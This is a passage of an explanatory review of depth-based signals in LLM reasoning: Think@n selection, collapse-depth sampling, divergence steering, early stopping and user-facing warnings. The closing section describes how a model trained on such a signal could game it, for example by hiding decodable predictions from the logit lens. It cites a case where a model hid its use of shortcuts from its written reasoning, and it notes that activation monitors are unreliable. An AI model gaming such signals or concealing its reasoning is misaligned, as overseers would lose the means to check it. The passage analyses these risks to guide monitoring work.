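| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

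Think@n matched or beat the ordinary vote in all eight settings and used about half as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it used about 155,000 tokens per question, compared with 308,000 for the ordinary vote. With the same model on GPQA-Diamond, self-certainty did better than Think@n and used slightly fewer tokens.

The differences are small when counted in questions. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 27.8 correct answers with the ordinary vote and 28.4 with Think@n. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, Think@n gained 1.8 questions over the ordinary vote, and self-certainty gained another 2.6. Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from voting. Single responses on AIME 2025 averaged 24 correct answers (80%), so the ordinary vote added almost four questions and Think@n's selection added 0.6.

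Even this gain is uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for the ordinary vote on AIME 2025. The figure is 92.7% in the main results but 90.0% in a comparison of different prefix lengths, with the same number of tokens. With the lower figure, Think@n's lead would be 1.4 questions.

### How much the ranking contributes

Any rule that stops half of the responses after 50 tokens, even a random one, saves about half of the tokens. The 24 stopped responses used 24 × 50 = 1,200 tokens. Subtracting these from the total for AIME 2025 leaves an average of about 6,425 tokens for each finished response, compared with 6,408 for all 48. The ranking therefore did not favour short responses, so length is unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy.

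To measure what the ranking contributes, the researchers would need to compare Think@n with a vote over 24 randomly chosen responses. A random half can also change the result of a close vote. If 22 of the 48 responses give the right answer and 26 give the same wrong one, the right answer will win a majority in a random half about 19% of the time. Such reversals help on some questions and hurt on others, but on average a smaller vote should be slightly less accurate. Think@n is about as accurate as the full vote, which is mild evidence that the ranking helps.

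The closest available comparison for Think@n is self-certainty, which also keeps 24 responses. Think@n did better in seven of the eight settings. But self-certainty scored 5.4 percentage points below the full vote on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, so it may select worse responses than a random choice would.

Chen and colleagues also found that Think@n's lead over the ordinary vote grew as the number of responses rose from 16 to 48. Keeping half of the responses worked better than keeping a quarter, which leaves fewer votes, or three-quarters, which lets in more weak responses. All these methods require answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a letter, so they would not work for an essay or medical advice without a way to group similar answers.

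### What 50 tokens can reveal

Reading more of each response did not improve the selection. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the results depended on the number of tokens used to calculate the ratio as follows:

| Tokens used for the ranking | Correct answers | Tokens generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.7% | 155,400 |
| 100 | 92.0% | 154,100 |
| 500 | 92.7% | 153,200 |
| 1,000 | 92.7% | 177,400 |
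| 2,000 | 92.0% | 198,800 |
| Whole response | 94.0% | 307,600 |

The best and worst results differ by only 0.8 of a question, so the dip in the middle may be noise. Still, if the ratio measured how much thinking went into an answer, the whole response should give a better estimate than its first 50 tokens, which are less than 1% of an average response. In those 50 tokens, the model has often done little more than restate the question. For example, the right and wrong responses to the geometry problem about a rectangle inside two circles both began by describing the circles. A ratio based on 50 tokens is also coarse, since one token changes it by two percentage points.

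An answer's opening may matter because it commits the model to a good or bad approach. Successful answers may also just happen to open with different wording, or ranking answers by their openings may have little effect. Evidence from other signals is mixed. Bulut's probe of the first four tokens could not distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same mathematics problem. Kirin's probe of the first 48 tokens often could on logic questions, but a simple text classifier did about as well.

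Researchers could have a model repeatedly continue high-ratio and low-ratio openings of responses to the same question. If both lead to correct answers equally often, ranking openings by the ratio has no value. If the high-ratio openings do better, the ratio predicts success, but it can't measure whether the model checks its work later in the response.

### Rewarding predictions that become certain late

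*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, July 2026) uses a depth signal while the model is still writing. The method measures how deep in the network each prediction becomes nearly certain. It applies the logit lens at seven layers and records the first one where the prediction's entropy is at most 0.25 nats (0.36 bits), or the last layer if none qualifies. The collapse depth D of a response is the average of these layer numbers divided by the total number of layers. In a 28-layer model, three tokens that become nearly certain at layers 12, 20 and 28 have an average of 20, so D = 20/28, or 0.71.

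The method rewards a higher D. Predictions from models trained further with reinforcement learning stayed uncertain until deeper layers than those from their base models. Within a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct responses also tended to have a higher D. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 17% in the group of responses with the lowest D to 41% in the group with the highest. But D only weakly separated correct responses from incorrect ones, with an AUC of about 0.6. The analysis also pooled 16 responses to each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of the pattern.

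Unlike the deep-thinking ratio, D doesn't compare a layer's prediction with the final one. If the model is certain of one word at layer 8, the token counts as early even if the model switches to another word at layer 28. If the final prediction is split evenly between two words, its entropy is 0.69 nats, so the token counts as late even if the split has not changed since layer 4. A high D can therefore reflect an uncertain output instead of late computation.

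To generate a response, the system writes a block of up to 192 tokens. It then picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. It does this ten times per block, for up to 16 blocks. The decision favours versions with a higher score,

score = 4 × log p + 5 × D

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. (The full rule also corrects for how likely each rewrite was.) Since D lies between 0 and 1, it can change the score by at most 5, which can outweigh a difference in probability of up to about 3.5 times. A more modest difference in D of 0.05 outweighs a difference in probability of only 6%. D therefore acts as a tiebreaker between versions that the model finds almost equally likely.

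Meng and colleagues tested the two terms separately and together on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tried a simpler approach, in which the system writes 16 complete responses and picks the one with the best score. DeepMind500 is another set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Signal used | Method | MATH | DeepMind500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Pick one of 16 | 68.4% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
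| Collapse depth | Pick one of 16 | 63.2% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Entropy of the final prediction | Pick one of 16 | 68.7% | 47.9% | 36.9% |
| Probability and collapse depth | Pick one of 16 | 71.6% | 54.8% | 36.2% |
| Probability | Repeated rewriting | 74.8% | 57.4% | 38.9% |
| Probability and collapse depth | Repeated rewriting | 76.7% | 61.9% | 42.6% |

Collapse depth did worst by itself but improved the results when combined with probability. Across three models and four benchmarks, adding it to repeated rewriting raised accuracy in all twelve cases, by a median of about four percentage points. It added only about 9% to the running time. The consistent gains are encouraging, but the twelve results share models and questions, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

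The tests give less support to the claim that depth matters more than the final prediction. The paper bases this claim on comparing final entropy, used with the simpler method, to collapse depth, used with repeated rewriting. When each signal alone picks one of 16 responses, final entropy does better on all three benchmarks. A fair test would replace D with final entropy in the rewriting score.

The gain on DeepMind500 is also surprisingly large for a tiebreaker. Adding D to the simpler method raised accuracy by 8.3 points, or about 41 questions, although D can change the choice only when two responses are close in probability. Counting how often D changed the choice, and how often the change was right, would show whether close calls are common enough to explain the gain.

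### Steering away from a shallow predictor

Another approach changes the probability of each token directly. Herrmann and colleagues, who introduced multiple token divergence, call their version divergence steering. It mixes the full model's next-token prediction with that of the small predictor according to a setting α:

steered(w) = ( [sin((1 − α)θ) × √full(w) + sin(αθ) × √small(w)] / sin θ )²

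Here θ is the angle between the two predictions after taking the square root of every probability. The result is the full model's prediction when α = 0 and the small predictor's when α = 1. A negative α moves the result away from the small predictor's prediction and favours tokens that are likely only under the full model. If the full model gives "Rome" a probability of 90% and the small predictor gives it 50%, then "Rome" gets 72% with α = 0.5 and 93% with α = −0.1.

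The best setting depended on the task. The researchers trained small models on four artificial tasks that reward valid and original sequences. Moving towards the small predictor helped when the model had to discover hidden connections, such as triangles in a network it had learned, while moving away from it helped when the model had to construct lines or circles of connected points. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and in all four tasks, tuning both α and temperature beat tuning temperature alone.

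In a creative writing test, a language model scored short stories by MiMo-7B on a range of criteria. A slightly negative steering strength, α = −0.1, gave the best score on ten of them, including overall impression, while the unsteered model was best on six. The most positive strength produced the least overwrought prose. The researchers tried seven strengths, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

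Steering did not clearly improve reasoning in preliminary experiments with large models. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that it may interfere with habits the models learned in later training. They also found that MiMo's correct answers had lower divergence. If low divergence caused correct answers, one might expect steering towards the small predictor to help. The lack of a clear benefit suggests that low divergence may accompany correct answers without causing them, although the method may be too crude to show a real effect.

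### Stopping a single response early

Think@n stops responses because others look more promising. Herrmann and colleagues propose stopping a single response when its divergence has been low for some time, since the model may have settled on a solution. They also suggest giving the model more computing power when divergence rises suddenly, but they have not tested either idea.

Low divergence can have other causes. A small predictor can easily continue a repeated sentence, so a model stuck in a loop would also have low divergence, as would one copying out a long expression before a difficult step. Stopping the looping model would save tokens but might leave the question unanswered, while stopping the model that is copying could prevent a correct answer. The DeepSeek-R1 response that corrected its answer about Python at step 38 shows that rules based on a probe's confidence carry the same risk.

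A stopping rule should beat a fixed token limit that uses the same average compute. Evaluations should also report how many answers change from right to wrong because of stopping, since an average can hide these losses among many easy questions.

### Showing users a depth reading

A chat assistant could display a depth reading, such as "low" or "high", beside each answer. Users would probably take "low" as a sign of carelessness, although a low reading is normal for an easy question such as "What is the capital of France?" The reading would have to meet at least four requirements to be useful as a warning.

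A depth signal needs a baseline for each model and type of task. The deep-thinking ratio isn't comparable across models or effort settings, so a raw value of 19% is hard to interpret. A percentile among the same model's responses to similar questions would be more informative, but the developer would have to recalculate the baseline after every model update.

Second, the developer has to calibrate the reading against actual errors. If the display gives an answer a 20% chance of being wrong, about 20% of such answers should be wrong. This requires many questions with known answers, which are easier to find for mathematics than for personal advice.

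Even a well-calibrated signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the developer sets the threshold so that the warning catches half of the errors. If the readings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines the number of false alarms:

| AUC | Errors caught | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
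|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 of 100 | 324 of 900 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 50 of 100 | 105 of 900 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 50 of 100 | 31 of 900 | 61% |

Meng and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.6 for collapse depth. At that level, if 10% of all answers are wrong, an answer with a warning has a 13% chance of being wrong, and one without a warning has an 8% chance. Users would soon ignore the warnings or waste time checking hundreds of correct answers. The signal can still help choose between responses, where a small advantage is enough, but it is too weak for useful warnings about individual answers.

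The third requirement is access to activations. Users of a commercial assistant normally see only its text, so the company would have to calculate the depth signal. This can take considerable computing power. In the largest GPT-2, the output step multiplies 1,600 numbers by 50,257 vocabulary entries, or about 80 million multiplications. Repeating this step for the other 47 layers takes about 3.8 billion, compared with roughly 1.5 billion for the model's ordinary pass. Reading only a few layers or tokens reduces the computation.

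Finally, the depth reading has to add information beyond the model's output confidence, which takes less computation. In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, divergence picked the correct response less often than output confidence did. A developer should compare answers with equal output confidence and check whether their error rates vary with the depth reading. The developer should also compare the reading with asking the model the same question again, since anyone can understand disagreement between two answers as a warning.

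A display that meets these requirements still might not help users. To test whether it does, researchers would have to show one group of users the answers with readings and another group the same answers without them, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many correct answers it rejects.

### Training on the signal

If a developer rewarded a model for a high depth signal, the signal could rise without any improvement in reasoning. The deep-thinking ratio, for example, depends on what the logit lens can decode. A model could keep its predictions in a format the lens can't decode until the last layer, so nearly every token would settle late even though the answers and the reasoning behind them hadn't changed. The model could also use fewer common words, which often settle early, or raise its collapse depth by staying uncertain at the output.

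Choosing among finished responses is less risky than training, because it leaves the model unchanged and can only pick from what the model already writes. Training repeats the selection thousands of times and changes the model to write more responses like the ones selected. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* describes a similar problem in its small training run, where a penalty on the model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less, but it kept using them.

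A developer could reduce the risk by using the signal only for evaluation. But ordinary training can still change the signal. The reinforcement learning in the study by Meng and colleagues did not target collapse depth, yet the trained models had higher values. Developers would have to check after each round of training whether the signal still predicts errors, preferably with a second measure that doesn't use the same lens.

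Models also have some control over their own activations, according to the forum post *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, so a depth signal may be unreliable even if nobody trains on it.

Anthropic, which has full access to its models' activations, is also cautious about relying on them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team is working more on monitors that read activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. These monitors are meant to detect misbehaviour rather than hasty answers, and as of December 2026 the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
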